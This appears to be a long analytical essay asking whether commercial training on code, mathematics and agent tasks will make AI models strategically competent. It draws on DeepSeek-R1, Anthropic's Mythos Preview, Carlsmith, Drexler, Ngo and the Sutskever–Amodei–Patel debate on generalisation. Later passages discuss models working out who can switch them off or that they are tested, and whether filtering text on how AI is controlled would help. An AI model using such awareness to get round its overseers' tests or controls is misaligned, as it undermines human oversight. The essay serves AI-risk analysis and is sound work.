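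DeepSeek wrote that R1-Zero developed habits such as checking and reconsidering without being taught them. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" did become five to seven times as frequent during reinforcement learning. But the longer paper also discloses that the pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, along with a lot of other worked reasoning. R1-Zero may have learned these habits from that data, in which case reinforcement learning only made them more common. Readers can't check Anthropic's claim against its pretraining data in this way.

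If Anthropic's account is right, training for ordinary commercial work produced a dangerous skill, but that skill is fairly close to programming. Programmers who fix software have to find its faults and understand what those faults could cause, which is a large part of breaking into it. The ability to combine several steps into an attack is more surprising, but it could have come from training in autonomous work.

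### Uneven gains

DeepSeek-R1's gains over DeepSeek-V3 were uneven, even within programming. R1 doubled V3's AIME score and beat 96% of human competitors on Codeforces, compared with 59% for V3. Its gains were smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where it repaired 49.2% of the software faults, compared with 42.0%, and on Aider's test of editing code, where it scored 53.3%, compared with 49.6%. If training on checkable problems improved a general ability, one would expect more even gains.

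DeepSeek explains that it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt takes so long. Skill at competition problems evidently didn't make up for the lack of practice. R1 was also weak at producing structured output and couldn't use tools such as search engines. DeepSeek expected to fix both problems by building training environments for those tasks rather than by adding more mathematics.

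Research is a harder case, because nobody can write a quick automatic check for a good research decision. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, includes three excerpts in which the model fell short of the company's own research scientists and engineers. It also describes attempts to fix such problems. Anthropic chose the three excerpts, so they can't show how often this happens. But the same model's security skills alarmed Anthropic, so a model can be exceptional at one kind of long technical task and still make mistakes at another that its developers consider worth reporting.

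DeepSeek expects this kind of unevenness to last for some time. It predicts that reinforcement learning will take models past human ability on tasks where results can be checked reliably, but it regards other tasks as an open problem. For writing, it had to rely on examples that people had prepared or checked and on a few hundred updates with a reward model.

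## Whether commercial training must produce strategic competence

Good strategy is hard to check automatically, so if DeepSeek is right, models should improve at it more slowly than at mathematics. Carlsmith nevertheless expects developers to have incentives to build systems that plan and understand their strategic situation. He gives three reasons:

- Such systems are useful. Selling a product or achieving a political goal means choosing actions by their likely results, usually among people with goals of their own.
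- They may be the cheapest way to get something else. A developer with little data on a task might do best to train a general planner that knows how the world works, then adapt it.
- They may appear unintentionally. A model trained to predict text might begin to plan internally because planning improves its predictions.

Carlsmith illustrates the point about cost by imagining that flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables. People who only want tables then give manufacturers a reason to make flammable ones. Similarly, a company that only wants a good office assistant might end up paying for one that also has strategic competence.

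Carlsmith gives the most weight to usefulness, but he doesn't claim that the outcome is certain. Translation, for example, doesn't seem to require strategic planning. He also thinks people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a machine will need for a task. He finds it unclear whether AlphaStar, a program that plays the war game StarCraft, does high-level planning, though one might have expected the game to require it.

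### General models or separate services

Strategic skill is easier to avoid if companies build a separate system for each job. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) describes two routes to AI that can do many things. On the task-based route, developers train for each task separately, much as engineers had to design a separate appliance for each use of electricity. On the generalisation-based route, a system handles new tasks with little or no training specific to them by reusing what it has already learned. Ngo's example is GPT-2, an OpenAI model that learned to predict the next word and then set records on language tests it hadn't trained for. He treats the two routes as parts of a spectrum.

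Ngo's other example is people. Evolution and childhood prepared us for modern jobs almost entirely through practice at other things, so general skills can come from unrelated training, but that training was very broad. Ngo includes social skills among those we gained from evolution, which means our ancestors had plenty of practice dealing with allies and rivals, while a model that only proves theorems gets no such practice.

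Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, took the opposite view of where AI was heading. He expected companies to develop a growing collection of AI services, with agents as one kind of product and not a "natural or necessary engine of progress" (quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*). LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service, for example, stops when it has translated the document. According to Ngo, Drexler thought this task-based approach would eventually give superhuman performance on a range of complex tasks, which Ngo doubts.

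Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2. Since then, the leading companies have mostly built general models and sold them through many products. The same model may write software and draft contracts. These models aren't specialised, although each job they do can still be bounded in Drexler's sense.

Bounded tasks don't necessarily need less skill, either. A service that negotiates one contract by Friday, within a fixed budget, fits the definition, but it would still need to predict what the other side wants and plan several offers ahead. Drexler's approach therefore gives more reason to expect limits on what AI systems pursue, and for how long, than on how well they can plan.

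Carlsmith thinks convenience will favour general AI, though he sees advantages in specialisation. A system that is good at cancer research but not at hacking or persuasion would be safer and about as useful for curing cancer. Specialised tools are also often better, as a good flashlight is better than the one on a phone, but people carry the phone because it is convenient. Similarly, one assistant is easier to manage than separate systems for email, scheduling and travel. There is also little training data for jobs such as running a company or designing a railway system, so a developer may need a model that can apply what it learned elsewhere.

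Specialised systems can also plan strategically when combined. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning with four systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would judge the plans legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of the four has the goal of increasing the company's earnings, but together they plan strategically toward it. People could check the work between steps, though Carlsmith expects competition to push companies to remove these checks as the systems get faster.

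### Three claims about what is inevitable

A person who says that commercial training will inevitably produce strategic competence could mean at least three things. The boldest is that training on code and mathematics is enough, whatever else a model learns:

1. A model can't solve sufficiently hard problems in code and mathematics without general skills in planning and reasoning.
2. Those skills work just as well in situations that involve other agents.
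3. Developers will keep training models until they can solve such problems.

Conclusion: any model with enough training in code and mathematics becomes strategically competent.

A model that was excellent at mathematics and programming but poor at strategy would count against this claim. However, the phrase "sufficiently hard" allows a defender to reply that any such model needed more training. To make the claim testable, its defenders would have to say in advance how good at mathematics a model must be. GPT-5.6 Sol looks like a counterexample because it was strong at research mathematics but weak at ARC-AGI-3's games, although part of its failure came from the software around it.

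The bigger problem is that strategic competence includes an accurate picture of one's own situation, and theorems contain no information about what a supplier wants or who can switch a computer off. Code contains a little more, because public repositories include programs for training and testing language models, but a model that had seen only code and proofs would still know very little about the people it was dealing with. Neither Carlsmith nor Ngo claims that training on code and proofs alone would produce strategic competence.

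It is more plausible that code and mathematics produce strategic competence when a developer adds them to broad pretraining:

1. Pretraining on a wide range of text gives a model knowledge of people, organisations and AI systems.
2. Training on code and mathematics makes the model reason reliably through many steps, either by teaching it to or by eliciting an ability it already had.
3. The model will apply this reasoning to what it knows about people and organisations without practising strategy.

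Conclusion: a broadly pretrained model becomes strategically competent after enough training on code and mathematics, even if nobody trains it on strategic tasks.

Carlsmith's points about cost and unintended planning are closest to this claim. The best evidence against it would come from a controlled bargaining test. Researchers would take copies of a large pretrained model, train them further only on code and mathematics, and find that they bargained no better than the original after ruling out format effects.

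Existing results support the second premise better than the third. Reinforcement learning often draws out abilities a model acquired in pretraining, sometimes in subjects far from the training problems. But training on code barely changed one model's score on a test of tool use, and agents trained in one environment usually gained little in others.

The remaining claim doesn't depend on transfer at all:

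1. Customers will pay for work that requires long plans among other agents, such as managing projects, making sales and negotiating.
2. Developers can train models to do this work directly.
3. Neither law, caution nor agreement between companies will stop them.

Conclusion: developers will build strategically competent models even if training on code and mathematics never improves strategy.

The relevant evidence is mostly about markets and policy. The claim that commercial training must produce strategic competence would be weaker if customers were satisfied with bounded tools and made the strategic decisions themselves, or if developers tried to train strategy directly and failed. Carlsmith writes that he would be substantially reassured if strategic planners turned out not to be uniquely useful.

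"Inevitable" is a misleading word for this claim, since governments could restrict such training and companies could decide against it.

### Sutskever and Amodei on generalisation

The dispute over how well models generalise bears most on the claim about broad pretraining. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 25 November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user points out the second. He finds this hard to reconcile with the same models' high test scores.

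Sutskever described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, but more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

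He suggested two reasons for the gap between test scores and usefulness. Reinforcement learning may make models too narrowly focused. Developers may also take inspiration from public tests when choosing what to train on, which would raise scores faster than general ability.

Sutskever is an experienced researcher, but these are his impressions, and he gave no measurements. He also has a commercial interest in the question, since his company is looking for a different way to train AI. Even if he is right, models might still become good strategists, because vastly more training could make up for generalising much worse than people do. Sutskever also believes that models could generalise better, since people already do.

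Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the current approach in February 2026 in another interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. He compared reinforcement learning to the early days of pretraining. GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of text (fan fiction, as he remembers it) and didn't generalise well to other kinds. Generalisation appeared only with GPT-2, which trained on a broad collection of web pages. Amodei recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough statistical regression it had never seen before.

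He thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change. Developers began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. He expects generalisation to increase as the range of tasks grows.

Amodei and Sutskever agree that models need far more data than people do. Amodei calls this a genuine puzzle but guesses that it won't matter. They disagree mainly about whether a broad enough range of training can make up for the difference.

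Amodei's comparison also counts against the idea that training on code and mathematics is enough by itself. He likens mathematics competitions to GPT-1's fan fiction, a narrow start from which one shouldn't expect much generalisation. He predicts that broad training will produce broad ability, which is a weaker claim than saying code and mathematics alone will produce it.

The comparison between pretraining and reinforcement learning is weaker for strategy. Pretraining can use text on any subject, but reinforcement learning can add only tasks that somebody knows how to score, which leaves out many strategic decisions. Amodei himself is very confident about tasks with checkable results, such as coding, but slightly less confident about tasks that are harder to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel.

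When Patel suggested that this distinction showed a lack of faith in generalisation, Amodei replied that models already generalise substantially from tasks that can be verified to tasks that can't. He gave no figures. The published results for DeepSeek-R1 are less encouraging, because it improved at open-ended requests mostly in the training stage that included them. But R1's training was much narrower than the kind Amodei describes.

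### What the market for environments shows

Patel's own argument for weak generalisation starts from the training environments that laboratories buy. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2 December 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach models to use web browsers or make financial models in Excel.

He argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is no point in teaching them all these skills beforehand, and that if they won't, human-like AI isn't close. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use, so the purchases suggest to him that the laboratories expect their models to keep generalising poorly.

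The market for training environments is active. Sutskever said he had heard that all the companies have teams producing new ones. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* compares environment building to data labelling, the earlier practice of paying people to mark up training examples. As an investment firm, Sequoia has an interest in promoting a new market. Labelbox, which supplies such environments, sponsored both of Patel's interviews and advertised its environments in the one with Amodei.

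Good figures on spending are harder to find. Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who writes of billions of dollars spent paying doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and example answers. That spending covers more than environments, and Patel gives no breakdown. SemiAnalysis, a research firm covering chips and AI, reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, 18 months of progress came from training after pretraining. This helps explain why laboratories want more environments, but it doesn't show how much of the progress came from transfer.

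Teaching a skill once during training may be more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately for each customer. Patel accepts this objection for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but he thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one workplace. A biologist told him that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel argues that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that nobody will build a new training programme for every such task.

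That is a good argument that today's models lack something valuable. It is less good as evidence about transfer, because a developer would buy an environment whenever the extra benefit was greater than the price:

(score with the environment − score from transfer alone) × value of each point > cost of the environment

Suppose a model completes 40% of a set of spreadsheet tasks. More training on code would raise this to 70%, and a spreadsheet environment would raise it to 80%. If each percentage point is worth $500,000 and the environment costs $2 million, the last ten points are worth $5 million and the developer should buy it. Yet transfer from code could have supplied 30 of the 40 points. If code didn't help at all, the environment would be worth $20 million, and the developer would make the same purchase. (These numbers are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them.)

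Buying environments therefore shows that transfer is incomplete, but it does not show that transfer is weak. The price would be better evidence of how strong transfer is. If laboratories paid a great deal for environments that taught only one program, and kept doing so as their models improved, transfer to that program would probably be poor.

Laboratories may also buy environments for other reasons. If, as Sutskever suggests, the environments imitate public tests, some of the money goes toward better scores at launch. When asked why anyone builds environments for particular applications such as Slack, Amodei said he could speak only for Anthropic. He said it aims to collect a wide range of data from which the model will generalise, not to teach every skill.

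Patel and Amodei can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same purchases. Testing models on kinds of work they haven't trained on would show who is right. If Amodei is right, scores on that work should rise as the number of training environments grows, and each new environment should add less to the score on its own task. If Patel is right, scores on untrained work should stay well below scores on trained work. Laboratories could easily run this test, and may have done so.

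The small published experiments fit Patel's view better, with one large exception: agents trained in the terminal improved about as much on new subjects as on the ones they had practised, because the tools stayed the same. But most of these experiments trained each agent in only one environment, so they provide little evidence about training in hundreds.

Patel's argument also concerns learning after a model goes into use, which differs from transfer from earlier training. A newly hired diplomat may be an excellent strategist and still not know how the office files its reports. Similarly, a model that had learned to plan from training on code could still need an Excel environment to learn where the buttons are.

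Environments for strategy would be harder to build than those for Excel, because results can take a long time to arrive. Sutskever expects developers to use "value functions", which estimate during an attempt how well it is going, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Without a good estimate, a business strategy that takes a year to succeed or fail provides one result a year. Simulations are much faster, but the model learns to do well in a simulated market, which again raises the question of whether the skill transfers to a real one.

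### Leaving strategic tasks out

A developer who wanted a good programming model without strategic competence could leave negotiation, business simulations and competitive games out of all training after pretraining. The model would still have been trained on a great deal of writing about strategy, because pretraining text includes military history, advice on asking for a raise, accounts of failed companies and textbooks on game theory. Sutskever describes pretraining text as the whole world "as projected by people onto text".

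Carlsmith made a similar point about strategic awareness in 2021. He wrote that training on large amounts of internet text seems "ill-suited to limiting their understanding of their strategic situation". He also warned that a sophisticated system might infer strategically important facts from information that seemed harmless. For example, a model might work out from ordinary software documentation that companies test models before releasing them. This was a judgment about the techniques of the time, and he didn't cite an experiment.

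A model could explain every principle in a book on bargaining and still accept a bad offer. The developer's plan would work if a model that knew about strategy stayed bad at it without direct practice. The experiments on other subjects suggest that this depends on pretraining. Practice on ordinary chat requests raised one model's mathematics scores almost as much as practice on mathematics did, apparently because it already knew the mathematics. But models trained on mathematics did very badly on zebra puzzles, which may have been rare in their pretraining data.

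Strategy probably falls somewhere between the two. People write a lot about it, but mostly afterwards, and they leave out the dull steps, the abandoned alternatives and the private guesses about what a rival would do. So pretraining probably teaches a model more about judging or recommending a plan than about carrying one out for months. If so, leaving strategic tasks out of training would limit a model's ability to act on a strategy more than its ability to give advice about one.

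Two earlier results suggest that leaving a skill out of training does not reliably prevent a model from learning it. A model with general instruction training but no special practice at three simple games won almost as often as one trained on them. Claude Mythos Preview reportedly became very good at exploiting security flaws without training on security tasks, though that skill is much closer to programming than negotiation is.

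Deciding what to leave out of training would also be hard. An agent that arranges a meeting between five busy people has to deal with conflicting goals. One that handles refunds has to consider whether a customer is lying, and one that works on a large software project has to plan over many steps. Carlsmith thinks that reinforcement learning on tasks with many sequential steps is likely to produce systems with longer-term objectives by default. A rule against all such practice would rule out many of the agents that companies most want to sell.

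Even if a developer prevents strategic competence by leaving strategic practice out of training, that might not last. If the developer releases the model's weights or lets customers fine-tune it, someone else could supply the practice, perhaps cheaply. A few hundred long worked solutions were enough to change how well one model reasoned.

The developer could go further and filter the pretraining text. Removing everything about strategy would also remove much of history, fiction, business and news, leaving a model that understood its users poorly. Removing only detailed accounts of how companies train, test and control AI would be more practical. But developers commonly tell a model in its instructions that it is an AI assistant and which tools it can use, so it would learn some of these facts as soon as it was deployed.

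A fair test of filtering would compare two copies of a model, one pretrained on the filtered text and one on the full text. Both would get the same training in code and mathematics, then the same small amount of practice at negotiation. If the filtered copy stayed far behind, filtering would have removed something that is hard to restore. If it quickly caught up, filtering would have removed a lot of useful knowledge while providing very little protection.
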